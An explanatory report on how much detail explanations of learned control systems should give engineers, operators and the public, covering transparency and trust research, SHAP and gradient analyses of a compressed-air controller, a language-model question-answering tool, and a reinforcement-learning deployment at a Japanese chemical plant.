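# How much detail operators and the public need in explanations of learned control systems

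## Learned controllers, their audiences and what an explanation can contain

A learned controller is software that controls a physical process, such as the cooling of a building, a chemical plant or a car, using a rule learned in training. Engineers choose what the software can sense, what it can do and what counts as success. Training, on recorded data or by trial and error, determines which action the software takes for each reading. The rule is often stored in a neural network, a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the controller opened a valve or applied a brake. Designers therefore add explanations and must decide how much detail to include. An engineer looking for a fault can spend an afternoon on a detailed trace, but an operator responding to an alarm may have less than a minute, and a passenger may only want to know why the car has stopped.

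Research on how much detail people need in explanations predates learned control. Much of the evidence comes from conventional automation, simulated vehicles, or systems whose behaviour experimenters scripted in advance, so the kind of system people were dealing with matters in each case.

### A fixed rule and a learned one

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) compares its trained controllers with a fixed feedback rule. While people are at home, the rule raises the heating setpoint (the target temperature) once a room falls more than 0.5 °C below the comfort band, and lowers the cooling setpoint once the room rises more than 0.5 °C above it. When the home is empty, the rule sets the heating setpoint to 18 °C and the cooling setpoint to 27 °C. Stating this rule fully explains what the controller does. For example,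 if the comfort band begins at 20 °C and the heating comes on at 19.4 °C, it does so because the room is more than 0.5 °C below the band.

The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller is a more refined fixed rule. It adjusts a valve or heater according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that PID controllers dominate the layer of industrial plant control that holds variables at their setpoints. They need careful tuning, but a tuned controller can be described by three numbers.

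Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with a trained one. As Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the controller receives a description of the situation (the state, *s*) at each time step, takes an action (*a*), and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. Training searches for the rule, called a policy and written π(*s*) = *a*, that earns the highest total reward over time. In a building, the reward might fall with every unit of energy used and every degree outside the comfort band.

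A learned controller can act ahead of events. In a simulation in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), one started cooling a room before anyone arrived. Around 09:30, when the occupants went from walking to sitting and so gave off less heat, it switched the fan to a lower mode and let the temperature drift up. Reactive controllers tended to overcorrect under fluctuating conditions. But someone who walked past early would have found the learned controller cooling an empty room for no visible reason, and it has no threshold that would explain the action.

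An explanation of that one action would help only a little. When a neural-network policy controls a chemical process, the action it computes now gives no information about its later decisions, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). Even a controller that performs well may run a plant very differently from the rule-based control its operators know, and *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that this can make them less willing to accept it. Explanations can cover a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy, and Saulières sorts more than 250 papers into these three categories.

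### Who receives an explanation

How good an explanation is depends on who receives it. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something in a given context and for a given goal. Their running example is a smart coffee machine, where the target groups could be the people who drink the coffee, repair the machine and program it. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, describe the resulting trade-off between completeness and comprehensibility. A complete explanation would be a full report of the system's behaviour, while a comprehensible one leaves most of that out, and how much can be left out depends on the audience.

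Audiences for explanations of control systems can usefully be grouped by what they can do about the system's actions. Engineers can change the system by retraining the policy, altering the reward or replacing a sensor. Plant operators and air traffic controllers cannot do that during a shift, but they can accept, change or reject an advisory, which is an action the system proposes. A supervising driver, who watches an automated car and takes over when it fails or signals for a takeover, often has only seconds to respond and usually has no proposal to consider, because the car is already acting. An explanation may change how passengers feel and whether they book again, but it seldom changes where the car goes. Bystanders, such as pedestrians at a crossing, and the wider public, as customers and voters, judge the system from outside.

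Audiences can also be divided in other ways, such as by the stakeholder groups in the transparency standard IEEE 7001. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) say that nuclear plant operators need automation whose behaviour they can understand and predict, while licence holders and regulators need to trace how and why a failure happened so that it does not happen again.

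One option for any audience is to show nothing. Skraaning and colleagues contrast automation that people can see into with automation so unobtrusive that they see through it, such as the electronic stability control that corrects a car's loss of traction. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of hiding how a system works. Its MCAS software, which was conventional and not learned, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing presumed that the function was fail-safe and left it out of the flight crew manual. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see or understand. But Skraaning and colleagues also think that making everything visible would almost certainly cause overload. For opaque learned systems, they suggest a middle course called "attainable comprehension", in which operators get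 a simplified rationale instead of the full workings.

### Four meanings of "more detail"

Detail in an explanation can vary in at least four ways, though people often speak of it as a single scale. Amount is how much there is to read or hear. Specificity is how precisely the explanation names the objects, values and causes behind an action. Depth is how far it goes beyond the action to the reasons, forecast and uncertainty. Timing is whether it comes before, during or after the event.

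Take an automated car that brakes for a cyclist. The messages below are invented, and each goes one step deeper than the last.

| Depth | Message |
|---|---|
| What | "Braking." |
| Why | "Braking: cyclist ahead." |
| What next | "Braking: cyclist ahead. Will stop before the crossing, then continue." |
| How sure | "Braking: cyclist ahead, 70% certain, view partly blocked by a parked van. Will stop before the crossing, then continue." |

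Messages further down the table are longer and more specific as well as deeper. An experimenter who compared the longest and most specific message, the one with the certainty figure, with the single word "Braking" could not tell whether depth, length or specificity had changed how much people trusted the car.

Each of them can vary independently. "Braking: obstacle ahead" and "Braking: cyclist 20 metres ahead, crossing from the right" both give the reason for braking and go no further, so they are equally deep, but the second is far more specific. Adding that the road is wet and that a lorry is close behind increases the amount of information without changing the depth. The best timing depends on the recipient: "Braking: cyclist ahead" is most useful to a supervising driver just before the car brakes, whereas an engineer can read it in a log the next day. Leue and colleagues mention a proposal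 to time explanations according to the recipient's level of attention.

None of this guarantees that the message is true. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation states what caused the action, is a separate property. The message about the cyclist 20 metres ahead would be just as specific if the car had actually braked for a shadow.

### The three-level transparency model

In research on how people work with automation, the dominant scheme for sorting the content of explanations is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) for people who work with autonomous agents such as military robots. The model builds on Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and projects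 what will happen next.

Their levels follow the same order, but describe what the display should offer the person:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints that shaped the plan.
- Level 3 is its projection of the future: the predicted consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of the forecast.

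In the braking example, "Braking" belongs to level 1, "cyclist ahead" to level 2, and the planned stop and the 70% to level 3. Later experimenters have sometimes tested uncertainty as a separate condition, so a "level 3" display may include a confidence figure in one study but not in another.

A display can leave out a level, even though situation awareness builds up in stages. When time is short, an operator may be able to decide well enough from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning in between. Chen and colleagues did not intend the numbering to mean that each level requires the one before it. Their later restatement of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the levels as independent.

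Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display that reveals an unreliable agent should lower it. They did expect transparency to increase workload, because operators have more to read and process, though a designer can offset part of the increase by having the system calculate the chance of success for them. Their model is more a way of sorting content than a proven design method, and Skraaning and colleagues found its test results too inconsistent to validate it.

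### Trust, reliance and safe operation

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work draws, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system, leaving it in control, or not intervening. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes the reverse case, in which someone has little trust in a system but has to rely on it anyway.

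Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks changes in what the system can do. If a car drives much worse in fog than in sunshine, a driver who trusts it equally in both may have about the right amount of trust on average but far too much in fog.

Over-reliance means following the system, or leaving it in control, when it is wrong or beyond its limits. Under-reliance means rejecting or overriding it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse in 1997, and many papers still use those terms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated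 controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Under-reliance can also reduce safety. Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The More You Know* that distrustful drivers would keep control of the vehicle even where the automation could drive more safely than they can.

A trust questionnaire cannot distinguish people who follow good advice from people who follow bad advice, because both can score high. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know on each occasion whether the system was right.

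Appropriate reliance on an agent does not guarantee safe operation. Among the outcomes Chen and colleagues list, the agent is wrong and the operator rightly overrides it, but then makes an incorrect adjustment that leaves the plant in trouble. An operator can also accept a bad setting without causing harm, because an independent safety system trips first. Collisions, breached limits and lost separation between aircraft are therefore worth counting separately from reliance.

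### An invented example with 100 actions

In a hypothetical example, a learned controller proposes 100 actions, 90 right and 10 wrong, and an operator accepts or rejects each one. The operator accepts 88 of the right actions and 8 of the wrong ones when given short explanations, but 80 right and 3 wrong when given detailed ones.

| | Short explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted (of 90) | 88 | 80 |
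| Wrong actions accepted (of 10) | 8 | 3 |
| Over-reliance | 8/10 = 80% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Under-reliance | 2/90 = 2% | 10/90 = 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 88 + 2 = 90 | 80 + 7 = 87 |

The detailed explanation makes the operator much better at catching errors, but correct decisions fall from 90 to 87. Right actions are nine times as common as wrong ones, so a modest rise in the rate of needless rejections outweighs a steep fall in the rate of over-reliance. An operator who accepted all 100 actions without checking them would also have made 90 correct decisions, so a count of correct decisions reveals little on its own.

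Which explanation is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Let *A* be the loss from accepting a wrong action and *R* the loss from rejecting a right one. The total loss is then 8*A* + 2*R* with the short explanation and 3*A* + 10*R* with the detailed one, so the detailed explanation is better whenever 5*A* is greater than 8*R*, that is, when a wrong acceptance is more than 1.6 times as serious as a needless rejection. This condition is easy to meet in a plant where rejecting a good advisory wastes some steam and accepting a bad one could rupture a vessel. It is less obviously met on a motorway, because a driver who takes control from a car that was driving safely may cause a crash.

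Which explanation leads to more correct decisions can also depend on how reliable the controller is. If only 70 of the 100 actions were right and the operator accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, the short explanation would lead to about 74 correct decisions and the detailed one to about 83. All these calculations count rejecting a wrong action as correct whatever the operator does instead, so they don't account for bad adjustments after a justified override.

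### Two opposed expectations

People who argue for detail usually expect it to expose errors. A driver who reads that the car is braking for a cyclist, but sees an empty road, knows that something is wrong. Others expect detail to overload or persuade people, so that they accept wrong actions, perhaps with more confidence than before. Research on AI advice in areas other than control offers support for both views.

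*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found in experiments that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard enough to make using them worthwhile. Over-reliance also fell when a bonus raised the reward for a correct answer, and rose when the explanations were harder to understand. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so a detailed explanation helps only if it makes checking easier than the alternatives. An operator in a hurry may not check at all. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

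A recent experiment suggests that the effect of explanations is closer to persuasion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports on 240 people who judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although the system was set to be right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions. Written explanations made decisions more accurate, but they also did so by making people more likely to accept the advice in general, which helps when the advice is right 75% of the time but would not if it were usually wrong.

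Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that compared people's reliance on advice with whether the advice was correct, and found similarly mixed results. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the results are weak evidence about licensed operators.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a single military simulation in which both effects appeared. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes. One condition gave them only the recommendation, a second added the reason (for instance, "dense fog ahead"), and a third also added the age of the information ("dense fog ahead, 1 hour"). When participants knew little about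 the alternative route, adding only the reason reduced complacent acceptance and improved their choices without increasing perceived workload. Adding the age as well returned performance and complacency to roughly their levels with no reason at all, although participants reported more trust than with the reason alone. The likely cause is ambiguity, since a reader can interpret "1 hour" in more than one way and cannot check which is meant.

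In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons helped little. They appeared mainly to worsen the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency.

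## Explaining a learned compressed-air controller to engineers

Engineers who train controllers want explanations largely to find faults. Wu, Yan and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners of reinforcement learning for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), whose work ranged from game software to wind farms and automated driving. One described a car that kept colliding with others in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the policy was treating the roundabout as an intersection with missing traffic lights, so the developers built a separate module for roundabouts. Another practitioner said it is hard to tell whether a strange-looking decision is a mistake or a correct move too sophisticated to follow.

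The same doubt applies to any learned controller that is supposed to outperform the one already installed. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve it for an industrial compressed-air system, using three methods that extract explanations from a trained policy.

### The plant, the controller and its reward

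The plant supplies compressed air to a tool factory. It has three compressors rated at 30 kW each, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off, and its tanks and pipes hold about 5 m³ of air. At each five-second step, the controller receives the system pressure, a forecast of air demand and the current load of each compressor. It sets a target output for each compressor, which lower-level controllers carry out. Bezold and colleagues trained versions with forecasts of one, three and five steps, so the longest forecast covers only the next 25 seconds. They also trained a simpler version with a single compressor.

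The reward is a sum of costs with a minus sign in front:

reward = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

The pressure penalty is α × max(0, *p*/*p*₀ − 1), where *p* is the actual pressure, *p*₀ the reference pressure and α a weight that the engineers choose. If the reference were 7 bar, a reading of 7.7 bar would give a penalty of 0.1α and any reading below 7 bar would give none. The switching penalty applies when the fixed-speed compressor starts and stops more often per hour than its manufacturer allows.

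The published formula has no term for pressure that is too low, so the best policy under the formula alone would be to leave every compressor off. Something else in the training presumably keeps the pressure up, and an engineer explaining the policy would need to know what it was.

The team trained the policy entirely in simulation, with parameters that came from factory measurements. They then compared it with the factory's installed controller, whose exact logic is proprietary, on about two weeks of recorded data. On one representative day, the policy kept the average pressure lower, stayed within the 8-bar limit and used about 4% less energy. The team left a comparison over many days to later research and reported no trial on the live compressors.

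### Probing with chosen readings

The simplest way to examine a policy is to give it a set of readings and record its output. The engineer picks a state *s* and computes *a* = π(*s*), the action the controller would take if it received those readings.

Bezold and colleagues held the pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and, at each one, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. Output rose smoothly with the forecast when there was a single compressor, but with three it rose in jumps as more machines turned on, much as it does in ordinary compressor scheduling.

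Probing needs little interpretation. If output had fallen as demand rose, any compressed-air engineer would have seen the fault in the curve. But probing covers only the states that testers choose. Four of the five pressures in this test were at or above the 8-bar limit, so the curves show little about the range in which the policy is meant to operate.

### Gradient sensitivity

Gradient sensitivity answers a narrower question: which reading, if it changed very slightly, would change the output most? For reading *j* in state *s*, the sensitivity is the size of the slope:

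*g*ⱼ(*s*) = |∂π(*s*)/∂*s*ⱼ|

Averaging over *N* states gives one score per reading:

*G*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *g*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ)

Bezold and colleagues averaged results across 800 randomly generated states. Pressure had the most influence in every version of the controller. With one compressor, hardly anything else mattered. With three, the first forecast value gained some influence, while later forecast values and the compressors' own loads had little. The policy does anticipate demand, as the paper says, but mostly for the next five seconds.

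The formula takes an absolute value, so an engineer cannot tell from a high score for pressure whether the output rises or falls as pressure increases. The score also describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the fixed-speed compressor starts when the network's output for it passes 50%. The slope could be the same at 30% as at 49.9%, but a small change in pressure would start the 30 kW machine only at 49.9%. Bezold and colleagues recommend these scores for ranking readings, not for explaining individual decisions.

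### SHAP attribution

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains an individual decision by calculating how much each reading contributed to the difference between the controller's output and a baseline. The method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the readings are the players and the controller's output is the payoff.

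A hypothetical controller uses two readings, pressure and demand. Its output is 40% of capacity when neither reading is known, 55% when only pressure is known, 50% when only demand is known and 75% when both are known. The credit given to pressure depends on whether it is added first or second, so SHAP averages the credit over both orders.

| Order in which the readings become known | Pressure adds | Demand adds |
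|---|---|---|
| Pressure, then demand | 55 − 40 = 15 | 75 − 55 = 20 |
| Demand, then pressure | 75 − 50 = 25 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

Pressure gets 20 points and demand 15, which together make up the whole change of 35 from the baseline. With *n* readings, the general formula is

φⱼ = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* and *j*) − *v*(*C*)]

where the sum runs over every set *C* of readings that leaves out *j*, |*C*| is the number of readings in the set, and *v* is the output when only the readings in brackets are known. The factorials weight each set by how often it would come before *j* if the readings arrived in random order. With two readings, each weight is ½, as in the table.

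The number of sets doubles with every extra reading. The compressed-air controller with the five-step forecast has nine readings and so 512 sets, which a computer can manage, but a controller with 36 readings would have about 69 billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods for avoiding the full calculation.

SHAP again ranked pressure first for the compressed-air policy, and usually ranked the first forecast value second. Unlike the gradient scores, it also showed the direction of each effect. Low pressure and high forecast demand pushed output up, while high pressure and low forecast demand pushed it down. Bezold and colleagues found the same pattern in nine cases that combined minimum, nominal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%.

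The two methods gave different rankings for one version of the controller, which had three compressors and a three-step forecast. SHAP ranked the load of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while the gradient scores ranked the forecast above every compressor's load. Both rankings can be right, because the gradient scores measure the effect of small changes in an input, while SHAP measures the effect of departures from a baseline. An engineer who saw only one chart would not have known that the ranking was in doubt.

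SHAP gave a stranger result for the same version after only five training iterations, when the policy still performed poorly. It ranked the load of compressor 1 above even pressure. Bezold and colleagues conclude that such analyses are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. That seems too strict for fault-finding. The chart may have described a bad policy correctly, and an engineer would want to catch a controller whose output depends more on one machine's load than on pressure. But to recognize the fault from the chart, the engineer has to know beforehand that pressure should have the most influence.

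### Where SHAP can mislead an engineer

A SHAP score merges a reading's own effect with its share of any effect that arises only in combination with other readings. In the invented example, pressure alone adds 15 points and demand alone adds 10. The remaining 10 of the 35 points appear only when both readings are known. SHAP splits those 10 evenly, so the final scores are 20 for pressure and 15 for demand, and neither shows how much came from the combination.

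*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a simulation of a metal-processing plant's cooling system. The learned controller had 36 readings and 13 actions, and it cut energy costs by 15.7% compared with rule-based control over a year of data not used in training. SHAP indicated that warmer water returning from the production line made the policy less likely to start a chiller, which looks backwards. The result made sense once the researchers plotted that temperature together with the temperature on the other side of a heat exchanger. When the gap was wide, heat could pass to the cooling towers without a chiller, and the policy started the chiller only when the gap closed.

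It is also hard to decide what an "unknown" reading means, since a neural network needs a number for every input. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) shows why this matters, using the example of two automated cars that both turn right at a road sign giving a direction and a distance. If the direction is hidden, one car chooses at random, but the other can still work out the turn from the distance. Direction therefore gets all the credit for the first car's turn but shares it equally with distance for the second, even though the two cars behave identically when the whole sign is visible.

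SHAP tools often fill in unknown readings from other recorded or generated states. Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 randomly sampled states. Random sampling can combine readings that never occur together in a real plant, such as high load on every compressor with steady pressure and no demand for air. Beechey and colleagues discuss filling in only values that are plausible given the known readings. This can give credit to a reading that the policy never uses if that reading is correlated with one it does use.

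The compressed-air study also added up the outputs for all the compressors before explaining them. If a drop in pressure raised one compressor's output by 20 points and lowered another's by 20, the drop's contribution to the total would be zero. The chart would not show an engineer why the policy had moved load from one compressor to the other.

### What an action leads to

Probing, gradients and SHAP explain how readings produce an action, but not what the action leads to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by Beechey and colleagues, showed that applying Shapley values to a policy explains its decisions but not its performance. Their later paper returns to the car at the road sign, where the sign explains why the car turned right but has no effect on the length of the journey if the left and right routes are equally long.

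In the compressed-air plant, a SHAP chart can attribute a compressor's start to a forecast rise in demand, but it does not show whether the pressure would have dropped too far if the compressor had stayed off. Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP values at successive moments while varying pressure or demand, but these values explained each action separately and did not forecast what would happen next. Their network also has a memory layer that can carry over information from earlier readings, and analysing one state at a time does not explain that layer's contribution.

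Neither industrial study tested whether an explanation helped anyone. The Bezold and Stobert teams judged the charts themselves, by comparing them with the physics of the plant. Wu and colleagues tested an explanation system on seven developers, who found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations with it than with a baseline method. The sample was small and the tasks were driving and a computer game, but the result is some evidence that engineers can find more faults when they have explanations. These studies offer no evidence on whether a plant operator would make better decisions with a SHAP chart.

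### TalkToAgent: asking a controller questions

Users also need to know which of these methods suits each question. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts language models between the user and the methods, so a person can type a question and receive a plot with a short written explanation.

The method was tested on a learned controller for a simulated system of four water tanks, a standard test problem in process control. Water drains from two upper tanks into two lower ones, and the controller sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. Each pump affects both lower tanks, so correcting one level disturbs the other.

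A question passes through the following steps:

1. A language model called the coordinator chooses a method and extracts its settings, such as the time and the pump voltage. If no method fits, it returns an error.
2. Ordinary software runs the method. Where the question calls for new program code, a second model writes it, a third checks the result against the request, and a fourth suggests corrections after a failure.
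3. A fifth model, the explainer, receives the plots and a description of the plant and writes the answer.

For questions about which readings mattered, the software uses a version of SHAP. For questions about purpose, it runs the simulator forward and splits the expected reward by objective and by time:

*Q* = expected value of Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ,ₖ

Here *r*ₜ,ₖ is the reward for objective *k* at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When asked about the controller's goal at 4,000 seconds, the system gave an answer that SHAP could not have supplied: the controller was allowing some extra pump effort to bring tank 2 towards its setpoint quickly, and would then balance both tanks.

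The remaining questions are counterfactual. Saulières gives the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation, which identifies what change in the input would have changed the output, for example "The second pump would have slowed down if tank 1 had been 2 cm higher." Kim and colleagues instead change the action and simulate what follows. A user can ask what would happen if a pump stayed at a fixed voltage for a while, if the controller behaved more cautiously, or if a simple on-off rule replaced the controller.

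To make behaviour more or less cautious, the software adjusts how far each new action moves towards the one the policy had chosen:

new action = previous new action + α × (policy's action − previous new action)

If the previous voltage was 4 and the policy outputs 6, a cautious setting of α = 0.3 gives 4.6 volts and an aggressive setting of α = 1.5 gives 7. In one example, a user asked why the controller did not hold the pumps at 2.5 and 7.5 volts for 200 seconds. The simulation showed tank 1 rising well above its setpoint and tank 2 falling well below its own.

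### How well TalkToAgent worked

Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and ran them ten times. With a few worked examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose the right method for 97.5% of them, while the smallest model tested did so for 88.7%. GPT-4.1 also extracted the settings correctly every time. This is good evidence that a language model can direct questions to the right tool, but the test did not measure whether the final answers were true.

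Writing code for a replacement rule was harder. The team made ten such requests in each of seven rounds and allowed up to ten attempts per request. Some of the code crashed because it called nonexistent functions or mixed up list sizes. Other code ran but did not follow the request. For example, one request required a pump to run at full power whenever tank 1 fell below a certain level, but the code did not do this consistently. Adding the model that suggests corrections greatly reduced failures. But the checker is also a language model, so a wrong rule that it accepted would presumably have counted as a success.

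Kim and colleagues found a bug in their SHAP code and published a corrected written answer beside a slightly different one. They reported that their conclusions still held. Readers cannot tell from a fluent paragraph alone whether the numbers behind it are correct.

A subtler case came from a question about tank 1, whose level at first moved in the wrong direction after a setpoint change. The user asked why the controller did not take the opposite action to limit that movement. Kim and colleagues read the simulation as showing that the opposite action did limit it, but made tank 2 behave worse. The full answer in their supplement instead states that the opposite action amplified the wrong-way movement and destabilised both tanks. The advice against the opposite action was sound, but for a different reason from the one the researchers gave.

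Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations themselves. No plant operators took part, and the paper reports no tests with other users. They instructed the explainer to keep answers under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) because "users may be distracted by too much information", but they did not test whether shorter or longer answers would have helped users more.

### From an engineer's chart to a message on shift

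An explanation for operators can leave out most of what an engineer needs to audit the policy, including the ranking of nine readings, the baseline and the comparison between SHAP and gradients. Showing the one or two readings that account for most of the controller's current action would be enough. Anyone who investigates later could open the rest with a click.

The remaining information needs to be translated into terms operators use. In the single-compressor version, pressure had a SHAP value of 0.374 on a scale where 1 is the maximum compressor output. Operators think in bar, and they need to know which machine is about to start, so the calculation would have to treat each compressor separately. A hypothetical message might read: "Starting compressor 3. Pressure is 7.1 bar and demand is about to rise. If the compressor stays off, pressure will fall below 6.8 bar in about 40 seconds."

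The last sentence has to be added because it tells the operator what would be lost by overriding the controller. Producing that sentence requires a simulator that matches the plant, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may not exist outside the laboratory. The message should also warn the operator when a sensor looks faulty or conditions lie outside those covered in training, since a SHAP chart of a decision based on a false pressure reading would look normal.

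Language models could write the explanations, but they make errors. The University of Stuttgart's *New AI assistant for the safe operation of compressed air systems* (2026) describes a pilot that combines a language model with a digital twin, a live simulation of the plant, to recommend actions such as fixing a leak. The system explains the state of the plant, not the decisions of a learned policy. The announcement reports over 90% accuracy on questions about compressed air but a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with up to 40% for standard models. Complex answers take ten seconds on average, which is acceptable for planning maintenance but slow during an alarm.

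Another option is to apply learning to a procedure that operators can already read. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* describes keeping the plant's written operating recipe and the simple controllers beneath it, and using reinforcement learning to adjust only their parameters. The paper reports that this takes much less data than conventional reinforcement learning and handles safety and quality limits better. Operators would see familiar steps with new settings, but someone would still have to explain why the settings had changed.

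## Chemical plant operators and reinforcement learning

For about six months, operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, typed a learned controller's recommendations into the plant's control system by hand. The controller then took over two valves. During those months, the operators could compare each recommended setting with the one they would have chosen, then watch what happened. The companies describe no SHAP charts or written reasons on the operators' screens, so the operators seem to have learned about the controller mainly by watching it.

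The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, and the controller came from Yokogawa, which supplies industrial control systems. All claims about the controller's performance come from these two companies. The fullest account is Control Global's 2026 article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. It reports a talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at Yokogawa's customer conference.

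### Two valves on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a heated mixture by boiling point. The column at Yokkaichi extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady, because fluctuations can spoil the product. They also had to use as much waste heat as possible, because the alternative, steam, is expensive.

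Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly and upset the column. The plant had tried to automate the valves with its existing control system and with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to choose setpoints for PID controllers, but neither worked well enough. Sakura said that ENEOS picked the column for this reason and did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked.

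The learned controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, an algorithm Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. A joint release from Yokogawa and JSR, which owned the plant at the time, cites technical papers from 2018 and 2020 (Yokogawa, 2022). Both papers concern a model of a vinyl acetate plant, so they support the algorithm in general but not the results at Yokkaichi.

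### From simulator to control room

The project began in August 2020. The team built a simulator of the column and trained the policy there, so that its early mistakes did no harm. Engineers then checked the policy against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and against live plant data. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

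The engineers sent the policy back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Explanation therefore influenced which controller the operators received, regardless of what their screens later showed. One of Wu and colleagues' interviewees described the difficulty of telling a mistake from a correct move too sophisticated to follow. The rule offers a practical answer, because the ENEOS team could reject the policy without deciding which it was, at the risk of losing a good one.

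It is unclear how the engineers judged whether behaviour was explainable. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its algorithm but gives no details, and the sponsored article does not mention how often a policy was sent back.

The operators' six-month review came next. They examined each recommendation and, if they accepted it, entered the valve setting themselves.

The team let the controller move the valves directly only after that. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limited what the controller could do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic functions that block unsafe operations) stayed active. Operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation at any time.

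### Thirty-five days, then four years

The first long run under direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, nobody had to take over manually and the column made no product outside its specification.

ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of tests. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had worked through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year and had cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure is not a 40% saving for the whole plant. The 2026 article repeats this figure for the same period and does not report a new measurement.

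In the article, Sakura also said the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. If that is right, it is a long time for a learned controller to run a real process. But neither the article nor the releases include operating data that outsiders could use to check the claim.

The companies' accounts also differ on whether the plant kept the same model. Yokogawa wrote in 2023 that the model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's undated customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, states that a new version "with even higher stability" went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old model would still have worked and the team improved it anyway. Whether the model changed matters to operators because a retrained policy may react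 differently from the one they spent six months watching.

### What a supervised trial can teach

A supervised trial shows operators many examples of what the controller does in their own plant and what happens as a result, which a written explanation cannot do. If the controller recommended changes around the clock, as often as operators had been making them, it would have made about 17,500 recommendations in six months, spread across the shifts. Someone who has seen a few hundred of these should have some idea of what the controller will do when the level drops or it starts to rain. Sakura said the long review "helped operators understand and trust the model."

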